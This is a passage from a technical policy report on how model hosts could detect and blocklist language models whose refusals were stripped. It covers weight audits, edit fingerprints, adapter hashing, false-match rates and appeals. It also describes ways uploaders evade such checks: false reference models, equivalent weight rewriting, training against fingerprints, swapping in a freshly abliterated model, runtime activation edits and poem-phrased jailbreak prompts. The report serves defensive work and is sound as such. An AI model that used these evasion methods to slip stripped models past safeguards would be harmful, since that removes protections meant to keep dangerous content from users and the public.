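Hurtado tested 57 public models that no longer refused and 37 harmless derivatives from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek's. The combined score had an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen stripped model would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time. The weights alone reached 0.90 and the activity gap alone 0.84. At the best threshold, the audit caught 53 of the 57 stripped models and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless ones. When Hurtado set the threshold on some model families and applied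 it to another, the audit caught 90% of the stripped models and wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless ones.

The task may have been a little easier on this test set than it would be for a host. Hurtado left out 14 models that were labeled as stripped but still refused, so the set contains few doubtful cases. The set was also small, because one workstation could fully process only 71 of the 273 models Hurtado had collected.

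Each measurement makes up for a weakness in the other. The activity gap misses some models whose makers deleted several refusal directions at once, but the edit to the weights still stands out. The weights can't show what an edit was for. The five false alarms were two of the set's nine merges and three ordinary fine-tunes. Hurtado also deleted a direction unrelated to the main refusal direction from one model, which scored the maximum $E_1$ of 1.0 but still refused. A stripped model that Hurtado had retrained to refuse again also scored 1.0 and refused. None of the 37 harmless models had strengthened refusals, so the audit would probably raise false alarms more often on a platform that hosts such models.

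Hurtado also tried subtracting a different reference from an abliterated copy of a Qwen3 chat model. Using the version without chat training instead of the chat version lowered $E_1$ only from 1.0 to 0.77, and the audit still detected the abliteration. Abliteration remained the largest single part of the difference, even with the chat training included.

This error would affect known-edit matching more if it got into the catalogue. Chat training made up about 23% of the edit's energy, judging by the drop to 0.77. If the list keeper had stored that mixed edit and the host also subtracted the plain version, the clean chat model would match the stored edit at roughly $\sqrt{0.23}$, or 0.48.

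### Who names the reference

The audit failed completely when the uploader supplied a false reference, which takes no training. Hurtado named an already abliterated relative as the base model for two stripped models, and both passed. If an uploader names the upload itself as its own base, ΔW is zero and there is nothing to measure.

Edit matching has the same weakness. If the uploader supplies a copy of the stripped model as the reference, subtracting one from the other leaves no edit to compare with the blocklist, however good the fingerprint is. Hurtado concludes that a platform should reject references supplied by the uploader and rely on hashes signed by the model's publisher, or on hardware records of how the model was made.

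A host can partly do this now. It could download base models directly from their developers, record their hashes and subtract only models from its own collection, treating the customer's statement as a hint. The collection has to include every official version. Hurtado also suggests running the audit on the reference itself to detect a stripped model presented as a clean one, but hasn't tested the idea.

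The audit can flag a stripped model that nobody has seen before, including one a customer made privately the day before, but it can't identify the model or give any evidence about its history. A match with a catalogued edit on a blocklist points to a particular model that somebody has already tested and documented, which gives the customer something definite to dispute. Matching also doesn't require the host to run the upload. A host might have reason to use both methods if matching produced fewer false alarms than the audit, but nobody has compared them.

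### Copied adapters

With an adapter, the host doesn't need to subtract the reference model's weights, because the file contains only the edit. A LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, for each matrix it changes, and the edit is their product multiplied by a scaling factor. It is also harder for the uploader to give a false reference, since an adapter usually works properly only with the model it was made for.

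The host has to multiply the two matrices before comparing anything. For any invertible matrix $C$,

$$BA = (BC)(C^{-1}A)$$

so someone can rewrite both files completely without altering what the adapter does.

Research on copied adapters has concentrated on image generators, where adapter makers complain that others re-upload their work. In *LoRA-Hash*, He, Chen and colleagues try to tell disguised copies from legitimate remixes, which a blocklist would also have to do. They compare the pictures made with the original and altered adapters, using a standard measure of how different two images look to people. If the difference is within a set amount, they treat the altered adapter as a copy. If it is larger, they treat it as a new work or a broken one.

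Their software computes the edit, puts every layer on a common scale and joins the results into one long row. It cuts the row into equal segments and takes the largest and smallest number in each. One set of bits in the hash records whether each segment's largest number exceeds the next segment's, and a second set does the same for the smallest numbers. They chose extremes because most of an adapter's weights are close to zero. Deleting many of those barely affected the pictures, but removing a few of the largest ruined them. A version that skipped multiplying $B$ and $A$ did little better than guessing.

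The benchmark used 500 adapters from Civitai and 11 disguised variants of each, made by adding noise, deleting weights or rewriting the matrices. With a threshold that wrongly matched 0.1% of unrelated adapters, the hash recognised 99.43% of the copies. In a stress test designed to be harder than ordinary traffic, it recognised only 50.64% at the same false-match rate. By calculation, unrelated adapters should match less than once in a million comparisons, but real ones match more often. The paper gives the usual explanation, that they inherit shared patterns from the base model.

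He and colleagues assume that the copier doesn't train the adapter further, and they leave language models to future work. A blocklist would also have to treat remixes differently, because a remix of somebody's drawing style may deserve protection as a new work, but a remix of a refusal-removing adapter still belongs on the list unless the refusals have come back. To apply the same kind of test to language models, the list keeper would compare how often each adapter complies with harmful requests.

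Another approach looks for a type of adapter, regardless of who made it. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) uses the strongest direction of the edit in each layer to judge what an image adapter is for without generating any pictures, which would help where generating them is itself a crime. Even when makers had hidden an adapter's purpose behind a trigger, the method could still detect part of the subject from the weights. Like Hurtado's audit, it sorts adapters into kinds and would not identify a particular adapter on a blocklist.

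### The test that is missing

No published study appears to have tested whether a host can recognise a known stripped language model by its edit, though several come close. Hurtado looked for any removal of refusals, and the studies of registered and copied adapters used image models. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* uses refusal directions and covers 76 derivatives, but it tests whether the fingerprint identifies the right base model.

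The missing test could use models that are already public. Researchers would choose several base models from different developers and catalogue the edits in perhaps a hundred stripped derivatives, some abliterated and some fine-tuned. They would then collect copies that other people had made from those derivatives, including files quantized at several levels of precision, further fine-tunes, and merges with published recipes. Copies made in the lab would be easier to produce but might miss the unusual settings that people use.

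The harmless models in the test matter just as much, and should include the developers' official versions, fine-tunes that share training data with a stripped model, merges, and models with strengthened refusals. Stripped models made independently need their own category, since matching one neither identifies the right model nor turns away a harmless customer. The software should have to find the base model itself, and in some cases the researchers should give it the wrong one.

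To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a thousand harmless models match, the researchers would need to test about 3,000 harmless models without a false match. Testing 37 without a false match would only show that the false-match rate is below about 8%. The researchers should also set the threshold on some base models and test it on others.

A small team could do the computing, since DreamFast's weight comparison needed no graphics card and edit matching doesn't require generating text. Most of the work would be establishing which public files descend from which stripped models, because the descriptions on Hugging Face are too unreliable to use as ground truth.

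## Checking a model at import and the cost of false matches

A host could start with the checks that need the least computing, so that they settle as many uploads as possible. It would look up file hashes first and compare edits only if no hash matched. Nobody appears to have built such a check for language models, so the computing estimates below are based on file sizes and the few timings that developers have published.

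Import services today mostly describe checks of whether a model will run. Together AI validates the file format and the model's fit with a base model the customer names, and Fireworks AI confirms that every file has arrived intact. Amazon Web Services' guide *Submit a model import job* describes an architecture check, and DigitalOcean's *How to Import Your Own Models (BYOM)* adds a licensing check. None of these companies mentions comparing uploads with known safety-stripped models, though a company could do so without announcing it.

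### One upload, step by step

Suppose a customer uploads an altered copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 at 16 bits per weight, which takes up about 16 gigabytes.

| Step | What the host holds | Data read from the upload | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash the files | List of SHA-256 hashes, about 2 MB | 16 GB | Under a minute |
| Name the base model | A 16 kB fingerprint for each base version | 0.34 GB | A few minutes |
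| Subtract the base model | The base model's weights, or a 40 kB summary of them | 4.8 GB | About two minutes |
| Compare with the list | 3,471 edit fingerprints of 20 kB, about 70 MB | None | Under a second |

Hashing adds little work because the host has to copy the files anyway and can hash them as they arrive. Sometimes the host could recognise an exact copy of a listed model before downloading it. Together AI, for example, lets customers import directly from a Hugging Face repository, and Hugging Face displays the SHA-256 hash of each large file. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* sets a limit of 200 gigabytes for text models. Hashing that much would take about 12 minutes at a minute per 16 gigabytes, or less if the host hashed several files at once.

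If no hash matches, the host has to work out the base model. Together AI requires customers to name one, but a false answer would defeat the comparison. To check the answer with the SELF fingerprint, the host needs to read only about 2% of this upload. A host that couldn't read the weights properly could compare outputs instead, but it would have to run the upload. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) takes this approach, relying on the observation that a fine-tuned model's outputs often stay close to its parent's.

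A host that supports few base models needs few references. Google Cloud's *Deploy models with custom weights* lists 47 models, counting each size and version separately. Their weights would fill about 8 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, and three DeepSeek models would take up roughly half of that. Keeping both the plain and chat versions would at most double the total. AWS also accepts models that customers trained from scratch. These have no base model to subtract, and the host would need some evidence that the customer trained them.

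The next step is to subtract the original weights from those of the imported model. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan looked for planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret phrase switches on, in five models. With subtraction, their method detected the backdoors perfectly in all five. Without it, detection was perfect on two, partly successful on two and no better than chance on the fifth.

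For the Llama upload, the host needs to subtract only the 64 matrices that abliteration usually edits. Skipping the rest also avoids the misalignment that an enlarged vocabulary can cause. At the pace of DreamFast's weight comparison, the subtraction would take a little over two minutes.

The random projection only adds and subtracts weights, so projecting the difference between two models gives the same 10,000 totals as projecting each model and then subtracting the totals. The host can therefore compute the totals for each official base version once and keep those instead of the weights. It should store them at 32 bits, because the edit is a small difference between two much larger totals. Each version then takes 40 kilobytes.

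The host could also identify the base model by subtracting each stored version from the imported weights and finding which leaves the smallest difference. This would take almost no extra computation, but it would fail if somebody had rearranged the weights.

To compare matrix by matrix, the software would divide the 10,000 totals among the 64 matrices, about 156 for each. The chance error for a single matrix would then be about 0.08, but averaging over all 64 would bring it back to 0.01. Comparing the model with all 3,471 blocklist entries takes only about 35 million multiplications.

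If the whole check takes five minutes, 100,000 imports a month would occupy about a dozen machines around the clock. Running a refusal test on every upload would take much more computing. At DreamFast's pace of half an hour per small model, it would occupy about 70 graphics cards around the clock, not counting the time needed to judge the answers.

### Adapters and quantized files

Adapters take much less computation to check because they contain only the edit. Cloudflare limits them to 300 megabytes and a rank of 32. Rank is the number of independent directions in which an adapter can change each matrix.

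The host should compare adapters with the entries for full models as well as those for other adapters. Abliteration has rank one, so an adapter can reproduce it exactly. With the notation used earlier, its two matrices are

$$B = -r, \qquad A = r^{\top}W$$

and their product is the same edit that abliteration makes to the full model. The fingerprint would score 1 against the full model's entry.

Some hosts avoid most of the difficulty with quantized files. Google Cloud doesn't accept quantized models, and DigitalOcean and Together AI accept only safetensors files, which rules out GGUF, the usual format of stripped models for home computers. A customer with a GGUF file would have to convert it, and would probably find it easier to upload the full-precision original, which is also easier to recognise. But safetensors files can hold quantized weights too.

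A host that accepts quantized weights would need a separate threshold for them. By the estimate for Mistral 7B, a four-bit copy of a listed abliteration would score about 0.24 against its entry, so a threshold of 0.4, which might suit full-precision files, would miss it. Rounding errors also lower the scores of harmless models. A harmless fine-tune that changed the weights by 2% and scored 0.4 in full precision would score about 0.12 after four-bit rounding, so a threshold between 0.12 and 0.24 could separate the two models. A fine-tune with the same full-precision score that changed the weights by 4.5% would still score about 0.23 after rounding, which is too close to 0.24 for a threshold to help.

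### How many flags would be wrong

A false-match rate that seems low can still make most flags wrong when few uploads are on the list. Edit matching has no measured error rates, but Hurtado's audit for removed refusals caught about 90% of stripped models and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones when applied to unfamiliar model families. At those rates, a host that receives 100,000 imports a month, 1,000 of them listed models, would get about 900 correct flags and 10,890 wrong ones, so only about one flag in 13 would be right.

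The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

where $p$ is the share of uploads that are listed models, $d$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the false-match rate. The table keeps $d$ at 90% and varies the other two. The 1% is only an assumption, and OpenRouter's public catalogue suggests that the true share could be lower.

| False-match rate | Wrong flags a month, if 1% are listed | Flags that are right, if 1% are listed | Flags that are right, if 0.1% are listed |
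|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 10,890 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 990 | 48% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99 | 90% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 99% | 90% |

Hurtado's test was small, so the 11% is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 22%, or about 3,000 to 22,000 wrong flags a month. Even at 3%, more than three in four flags would be wrong, so Hurtado recommends that a flag prompt a review of the model rather than a rejection.

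If each flag took half an hour to review, the 11,790 flags at the 11% rate would require about 37 full-time staff, and the 910 flags at a rate of 1 in 10,000 would require three.

### When a host could refuse automatically

An exact hash match is enough for automatic refusal if the list keeper has confirmed the entry. False matches are practically impossible, so the remaining risk is a mistake in the list, which would affect every customer who uploaded the wrongly listed model.

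For edit matching, a false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 would justify automatic refusal if about 1% of uploads were listed models. About one refusal in 90 would be wrong, which an appeals process could handle. If only 0.1% of uploads were listed models, one refusal in ten would be wrong, and the host would need a false-match rate of 1 in 100,000 to bring that back to about one in 90. At a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000, a person should review each match before the host refuses anything. At a false-match rate of 1% or higher, a match should only trigger another automated test.

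False matches wouldn't be spread evenly across customers. A company whose harmless model happened to resemble a listed one could get the same false match each time it uploaded a new version. Ten wrong refusals a month could therefore all fall on one customer and keep it from updating its product for weeks.

A false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 also has to hold for the whole upload, which the host may compare with many entries. If a base model has 200 entries and the errors are independent, each comparison can have a rate of at most 1 in 2 million. With all 3,471 entries, the limit would be 1 in 35 million, so identifying the base model first reduces errors as well as work. In practice, the requirement is somewhat less strict because the errors would overlap: a harmless model that resembles one entry will often resemble several.

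Showing that the rate is low enough would require testing about 30,000 harmless models without a false match, and those models would have to resemble what customers upload. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes how a threshold can fail when they don't. The researchers detected backdoors from weight differences and set the threshold using clean models all trained the same way. They then tested six clean models, and two that had learned at a quarter of the usual speed scored 5% and 6% above the threshold. Rescaling each weight difference to a standard size removed both false alarms without missing any backdoored models.

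Cosine similarity ignores the size of an edit, so edit matching wouldn't fail in exactly this way. It could still fail on a kind of harmless model that the test left out, such as one trained on a newly popular dataset.

A host could test the check realistically on its own traffic by running it for a month without refusing anyone and having reviewers look at every match. With 100,000 imports, the reviewers would see the false matches that customers would have experienced. They wouldn't learn how many listed models the check had missed, because the host would need copies of known models to measure that.

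A host that also tested the behaviour of flagged models could use a less accurate fingerprint. In the example, a 1% false-match rate would flag 1,890 uploads a month. Sending each one a set of harmful requests would take about 945 hours of graphics-card time in total, so one or two cards would be enough. A harmless model that matched because it shared training data with a listed one should still refuse about as often as its base model, so the host could let it through. During the test, the host can store the upload without letting the customer deploy it. Fireworks AI already holds models in a similar state until its own validation succeeds.

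### Forced matches

Error rates measured on ordinary uploads don't hold when someone is trying to cause errors. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) examined NeuralHash, which Apple had designed to find known abuse images on customers' devices. It found that attackers could evade detection or force false matches, known as collisions, and warned that they could use these matches to frame innocent users.

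Model fingerprints are vulnerable to the same attack, because billions of weights can be set in countless ways to produce any chosen set of 10,000 totals. The list keeper could give hosts a second set of totals, made with an unpublished recipe. A model forged using only the public recipe would almost certainly not match the second set. The extra fingerprints would add 70 megabytes.

### What to tell the uploader

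A customer may not know that a model is stripped, because names and descriptions are unreliable and the host may not have tested it. Microsoft tells users of its Foundry platform that it hasn't evaluated the open models from Hugging Face or Fireworks AI, and advises them to run their own safety evaluations. A refused import may be the customer's first sign that something is wrong.

Existing services differ in how well they explain a failed import. DigitalOcean uses one "Failed" status for several problems, from missing files to an unsupported architecture, and suggests checking the files and trying again. Together AI returns the rule that the upload broke, the severity and a description of the problem. Together AI's approach suits a blocklist better, since a customer who gets a vague error would probably upload the same model again.

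The notice should state:

- whether a file hash or an edit matched
- which listed model it matched, with that model's base version and the date of the entry
- the evidence for the entry, including the refusal rates of the listed model and its base
- whether the host has refused the upload or is holding it for review, and for how long
- how to appeal, and what evidence would help
- where to get the developer's official version

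Including the exact score in the automatic notice would help an honest customer see how close the case was, but it would also let someone trying to disguise a listed model make small changes to the model, upload it again and see whether the score fell. The host could instead give the score to the person who decides the appeal. The notice also shouldn't accuse the customer of anything, because a match doesn't show what the customer meant to do with the model.

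### Deciding an appeal on evidence

A customer might argue that the match is wrong, that the blocklist entry is wrong, that the model now refuses harmful requests again, or that a legitimate purpose justifies using it. Tests can help settle the first three claims, but the last is a policy decision for whoever runs the appeals.

If the customer disputes the match, the reviewer can use the list keeper's stored copy of the weights to compare the full edits rather than the 10,000 totals. If the full edits don't match, the fingerprint produced a false match and the host should accept the upload.

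If they do match, shared ancestry may still explain it. Suppose the customer's model and the listed one both descend from a harmless role-play model, and the maker of the listed one later removed its refusals. Subtracting the original Llama's weights from both models leaves the changes from role-play training in each, so the results resemble each other. The customer can name the role-play model, and the reviewer can download it from its publisher and subtract its weights instead. Little similarity should then remain unless the customer copied the listed model, in which case both will still contain the edit that removed the refusals.

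Training records, such as the dataset, the settings and copies of the model saved during training, can support the customer's account. They are weaker evidence than the weights because someone could produce them afterwards. A reviewer could check the records by repeating part of the training, but that would be worth doing only in a serious dispute.

To settle whether the model refuses, the reviewer should compare it with its base model, as the list keeper did for the entry. The language models used to judge answers can disagree, though. Hurtado used one to label answers and another, from a different family, to check the labels. Their agreement was 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. For an appeal, two such judges could label every answer, and a person could read those on which they differed.

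If the upload refuses about as often as its base model, it no longer has the property that put the listed model on the blocklist, so the host has good reason to accept it, even if traces of the listed edit remain.

If the same test shows that the listed model refuses as often as its base model, the mistake is in the catalogue. The list keeper would then need to remove the entry, because even if one host accepted a customer's upload, every other host with the list would keep rejecting the same model.

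## Ways a listed model stops matching

A customer can upload to a host a listed model in a form that no longer matches its entry, or a safety-stripped model that isn't on the list. The table shows what each way around the list requires of the uploader.

| What happens | Cost to the uploader | What the host can still recognise | What the list keeper can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary changes, such as further training, merging or quantizing | Nothing extra | The base model, and often the edit | Add entries for popular altered copies |
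| Deliberate disguise | Skill, computing time and the risk of damaging the model | Usually the base model | Choose measures that ignore equivalent rewriting |
| Replacement with a newly stripped model | Minutes, for a small model | The base model, and sometimes a similar edit | List new models sooner |
| Suppressing refusals while the model runs | Control of the software that runs the model | Only the developer's official release | Nothing |

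### Changes made for other reasons

Many customers would make a listed model stop matching without meaning to. Fine-tuning it on company documents adds changes that dilute the listed edit and lower its score. Merging it with other models does the same. Lin and colleagues describe a role-play model made in three stages from six models, two of them uncensored. If all six had equal shares and unrelated edits of equal size, each edit would match at $1/\sqrt{6}$, or about 0.41, barely above a threshold of 0.4.

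Merging can weaken a model's tendency to answer harmful requests as well as its fingerprint match. In tests by Lin and colleagues, one merge answered 58% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, while its two parents answered 85% and 47%. A merge that no longer matches may therefore refuse some of these requests again, and the list keeper should retest it before adding it. Quantized copies keep the behaviour, answering 68% of the requests compared with 72% for the models they were made from. They are also by far the most common kind of modified copy, so they deserve most of the effort.

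The list keeper can collect the popular quantized copies and merges and list them separately, but not a fine-tune that a customer made privately. For that, the host would have to rely on the edit fingerprint still matching after the fine-tuning, or on a refusal test.

### Disguise

Someone who expects a check can rewrite a model's weights in an equivalent form. The ICS and SELF fingerprints were designed to withstand this. Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of rewriting on OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. The query and key weights changed greatly, but the model's output scores moved by less than 0.001. Its SELF fingerprint moved by at most 0.026, far below the limit of 24 for related models.

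Edit matching is more vulnerable to reordering because it subtracts the base model's weights from the upload's. If the two are in different orders, the difference consists almost entirely of the mismatch. By the same arithmetic as before, a listed abliteration would score about 0.01 against its own entry, which is no better than chance. But the host has a copy of the base model, so it can work out the new order by pairing rows and columns that hold nearly the same numbers, then restore the old order before subtracting.

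If somebody has instead multiplied one attention matrix by an invertible matrix and its partner by the inverse, the host can subtract products of the two. With $W_V$ as the value matrix and $W_O$ as the output matrix, the product and the trace that abliteration leaves in it are

$$Y = W_O W_V, \qquad \Delta Y = -\,r\,r^{\top} Y$$

The invertible matrix cancels inside $Y$, and the edit has the same rank-one form as before. Nobody appears to have tried this on real stripped models. Rewriting also stands out, because people have little reason to do it apart from the rearrangements that conversion programs make. A host that recognises the base model but not the arrangement could hold the upload and ask the uploader why it was rearranged.

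Training a model until it passes a known check is harder to counter than rewriting its weights. An exact identity can undo a rewrite because the model's behaviour stays the same, but training changes the behaviour a little, and no identity connects the weights before and after. The only limit on this training is that the model has to remain useful.

That limit protects whole-weight fingerprints well. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B specifically to move its SELF fingerprint, and the distance from the original stayed below 17 even when the model became much worse at predicting text. When they tried to make it pass for Qwen2.5-7B, the result was still about 53 from Qwen and 6 from the original, and its predictions were ruined. A host can therefore expect to identify the base model even when someone has tried to hide it.

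The limit hardly protects an edit fingerprint. Abliteration changes the weights by about 1.6%, and developers' own chat training can change them several times as much without harming the model. Someone could therefore change the weights enough to push the listed edit's score below any workable threshold and still have a usable model.

Keeping the fingerprint recipe secret would stop forged matches, but it wouldn't stop someone from evading the list. They can change the safety-stripping edit so that the model scores low under every recipe. The model must still comply with harmful requests to serve their purpose, so the host can fall back on testing its behaviour.

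Disguising a listed model takes more skill than stripping the base model again, so it makes sense mainly for a model that is hard to reproduce, such as one fine-tuned on data that nobody else has.

### Replacement

Replacement is the biggest gap in the scheme, because it would defeat even a perfect fingerprint. A customer whose upload the host refuses can make a new model from the same base or download one that isn't on the list yet. According to NPR, the tool that automated abliteration needs two lines of instructions and can finish in a few minutes.

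The number of published models waiting for an entry is the production rate multiplied by the listing delay. With 338 originals a month and a delay of 14 days, it is

$$338 \times \frac{14}{30} \approx 158$$

The table compares this with the rate before the tool appeared.

| Listing delay | Unlisted originals at 89 a month | Unlisted originals at 338 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3 | 11 |
| 7 days | 21 | 79 |
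| 14 days | 42 | 158 |
| 30 days | 89 | 338 |

An exact-hash list would be further behind because it needs an entry for every repackaged copy. 10a Labs counted 879 to 1,077 uploads a month in early 2026, and at that rate a 14-day delay leaves 410 to 503 repositories unlisted.

The rate of 338 originals a month comes from data that end in early March 2026, and nobody appears to have published a newer one. The closest substitute is the growth in abliterated models on Hugging Face, from the 4,800 that Orr counted in March to the 6,000 that NPR reported at the end of May, or roughly 500 to 600 a month. That figure includes repackaged copies, leaves out models stripped in other ways, and comes from two counts that may have used different searches. It can't replace the 338, but it gives no sign that production has collapsed.

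The list keeper could shorten the delay by publishing provisional entries as soon as it finds a model and confirming them later. A host would ask questions about a provisional match and refuse only a confirmed one. This would help with customers who happen to pick a recent model. It would do little to stop a customer looking for an unlisted model, who needs only one and would still have 11 to choose from after a one-day delay.

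The arithmetic also leaves out models that their makers never published. If someone strips a model and uploads it straight to a host, the list keeper can't find it. The host might still catch it if a listed model was made the same way, since deleting nearly the same direction produces similar edits. The automated tool made more than half of the originals in early 2026, so such matches could be common, but nobody has measured how similar the tool's edits to the same base model are to one another.

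A customer refused by one host may not need to import a model at all. 10a Labs describes Venice.ai, a company that commissioned a stripped version of a Mistral model and sells access to its uncensored models from $0.20 per million input tokens. Other people have made 73 repackaged copies of the commissioned model. A blocklist that only some hosts adopt would push some customers to services like this one.

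### Suppressing refusals while the model runs

A customer can also leave the published weights unchanged and alter the model's activations as it runs, as Arditi and colleagues did when they erased the refusal direction. A host that hashed the uploaded file would get the same hash as the official release.

The customer needs control of the software that runs the model. People who rent a bare machine have that control, but customers of an import service usually don't, because the host runs the model and they only exchange text with it. A host that accepts a customer's code along with the weights has to treat the code as part of the upload.

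Prompts can also get around refusals. NPR mentions people who phrase harmful requests as poems. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* points out that such prompts take expertise to write and that developers can patch against them, whereas a stripped model complies with a plain request. The list doesn't address such prompts, so the host's remaining defence is to filter requests and answers, which would also stop some of the harm from stripped models that the list misses.

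### Covering uploads rather than models

A list with gaps could still catch most uploads of stripped models if customers tend to bring the same few. If $s_i$ is the share of those uploads that are copies of model $i$, then

$$\text{coverage of uploads} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{list}} s_i$$

and a short list of popular models can do better than a long list of obscure ones.

Downloads suggest that use is uneven. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the 20 accounts with the most downloads held 54% of the repositories and drew 85.8% of the downloads. One of them, a bulk repackager, held 18.5% of the repositories and drew 21.5% of the downloads. The other 19 held about 35% of the repositories and drew 64% of the downloads.

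Most models on Hugging Face get little attention. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning From the Best*, collected about 2.67 million repositories and kept the 967,002 that were at least six months old and at least 300 megabytes. Of those, 66,909 (7%) had two or more likes. Within this smaller group, likes and downloads had a correlation of only 0.36, so a list keeper who ranked models by likes would miss many that people use.

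There is also some evidence about what people run, not just what they download. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable machines running open models. They overwhelmingly ran the same few models in identical formats, and exact hashes work best in that situation. But people set up these machines themselves, and the finding covers open models in general, so it is only indirect evidence about stripped models at import services.

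Popularity also affects how much the listing delay matters. Wu and colleagues left out repositories less than 180 days old because they may not have had time to build up stable downloads. If imports build up as slowly, the 158 newest stripped models would account for few uploads. New stripped models could account for many uploads, however, when a developer releases a strong base model and people rush to get the first stripped version. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found that jumps in the number of uncensored models seemed to follow major releases.

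Hugging Face has data that could show what share of a stripped model's downloads falls in its first 14 days. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used this data, combining the site's weekly download history since June 2020 with records of which models people made from others. Outsiders couldn't fully repeat the study because it used internal counts, with duplicates removed, that are more precise than the public ones.

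Hosts have even better evidence in their import records. A host could check past imports against a catalogue of stripped models and report how many customers brought each model and how old it was at the time. If ten models made up most of the matches, a short, well-checked list would be enough, but if nearly every match was a different model, the list would need to be long and updated quickly. These figures would miss uncatalogued models, so the host would also need to run refusal tests on a random sample of imports.

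### What happened to malware hash lists

Security companies have much longer experience with lists of known bad files. The IETF's *Indicators of Compromise* (2023), a guide from the body that develops internet standards, ranks the clues defenders use by how hard they are for an attacker to change. File hashes are at the bottom. They are the most precise clue and the most fragile, since an attacker can change one by recompiling the program. The attacker's overall methods are at the top. For stripped models, exact hashes would also be at the bottom, with edit fingerprints higher up and the model's behaviour near the top.

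The hash of a malware file found on one machine usually won't protect any other. eWEEK reports that 97% of the malware the security firm Webroot saw in 2015 was a unique variant, recorded on only one machine. Microsoft gives a similar figure, about 96%.

Published lists also cover only part of what is circulating. The security company Stairwell examined 769 threat reports from 2023 to mid-2025, according to TechIntelPro's *Stairwell report uncovers massive malware blind spot in enterprise security*. The reports contained 10,262 hashes, and Stairwell found 16,104 further malware variants, so the published hashes covered about 39% of the files identified. Stairwell sells a way to find such variants, so it has an interest in the result.

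A file can be rare without being disguised malware. Jonas, Herley and colleagues (2011) collected file reports from 20.7 million Windows machines over 13 months and found that more than half of all files, including harmless ones, appeared on only one machine. Trend Micro's *Exploring the Long Tail* could label less than 17% of 1.8 million downloaded files as either harmful or harmless, even two years after they first appeared. A host would face the same difficulty because most legitimate fine-tunes are also one of a kind, and a model's absence from every list would not show whether its safety training had been stripped.

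Defenders keep using hashes because they take little effort to use and give clear results. iTnews' *UK cyber agency signs its first IETF RFC* quotes a co-author of the IETF guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who says that indicators such as hashes are a relatively simple way to detect malicious activity and tie it to a specific actor, and are easy to share quickly. They also let an organisation search its old records for attacks it missed. A host could likewise check models it imported before the list keeper found them. eWEEK notes that no antivirus company relies on hashes alone, and that they serve as a first line of defence backed by other checks.

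Stripped models should be easier to blocklist than malware, at least at first. Malware distributors choose which file each victim receives and can make every copy different, whereas a stripped model's maker publishes one file for everybody. The customer who uploads that file to a host usually had no part in making it.

Stripped models are also far fewer than malware samples. Their makers publish about 11 originals a day, few enough for people to examine each one. A security company can collect over a million unique files a day, according to Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti. Huntress' *Malware Statistics You Can’t Ignore* reports that one repository of Windows malware grew from 920 million samples to 995 million between 2024 and 2025, or about 205,000 a day.

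This advantage could disappear if hosts started blocking. Three accounts make half of the repackaged copies, and the largest uses a partly automated process. Such an account could easily give every download a slightly different file, and exact hashes would then become outdated as fast as malware hashes do. An edit fingerprint should still match despite small random differences, which is a reason to develop one even if exact matching works well today. The automated tool's creator told NPR that he is already working to keep it available if platforms take down abliterated models.

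### Whether friction is worth having

One conclusion is that a blocklist stops only careless customers. A customer who learns of a refusal can get a replacement model within minutes, and people who plan serious harm have the strongest reason to look for one. Lin and colleagues also found that experienced users on underground forums share scripts and guide newcomers through building their own uncensored systems. On this view, the list sorts customers by how much effort they make, which may have little to do with how dangerous they are.

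Most uploaders make no effort to hide, so a simple obstacle has value. Makers label stripped models openly, and Civitai reported blocking hundreds of unaltered re-uploads. New GitHub applications that 10a Labs linked to ready-packaged versions rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 in late 2025, which also supports this conclusion. The most widely used family of stripped models holds that position mainly because it is available by default in the Ollama registry.

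This evidence suggests that people take up what is easy to get, although interest in AI applications of all kinds grew over the same period, which could explain part of the rise. It doesn't show what people do when an easy option disappears. Developers who have already built something around a stripped model would probably look for a substitute.

The two sides disagree mainly about what customers do after a host blocks their upload. In the earlier example, a host received 1,000 listed models a month and caught 900. If one blocked customer in ten gave up, the list would prevent 90 uploads a month, and if half gave up, it would prevent 450. The host would count 900 blocked uploads either way, so that count can't settle the argument. A host could learn more by checking whether blocked accounts soon upload another model with the same base, and by testing whether those models also lack refusals.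 It wouldn't see the customers who went to another service or ran the model at home.

The list would help some careless people. A customer who picked a model by its benchmark scores, without knowing that somebody had removed its refusals, would probably switch to the official version once told.

There is strong support for the claim that a list can't stop a determined person, because a listed model is so easy to replace. A list might plausibly reduce casual use, but this is untested. That uncertainty matters less when a check is easy to run and rarely wrong. Looking up file hashes takes a host almost no effort and practically never refuses the wrong model, so it is worth doing even if only a few customers give up. Edit matching brings reviews, appeals and some wrongful refusals, so a host would need evidence that it changes what customers do before adopting it.

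## Who would keep the list and decide what goes on it

Even with a perfect matching method, hosts would refuse the wrong models if the list were wrong, so it matters a great deal who decides what goes on it. Child-protection bodies can cite criminal law when deciding what to list. The keeper of a list of stripped text models would have to set its own criterion and persuade hosts to accept it.

### Why the criterion is harder than for abuse images

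IWF analysts judge whether an image is illegal. That test rarely helps with a stripped text model. Britain and the EU have written rules against AI tools made for sexual imagery, but these don't make a text model illegal merely because someone removed its refusals.

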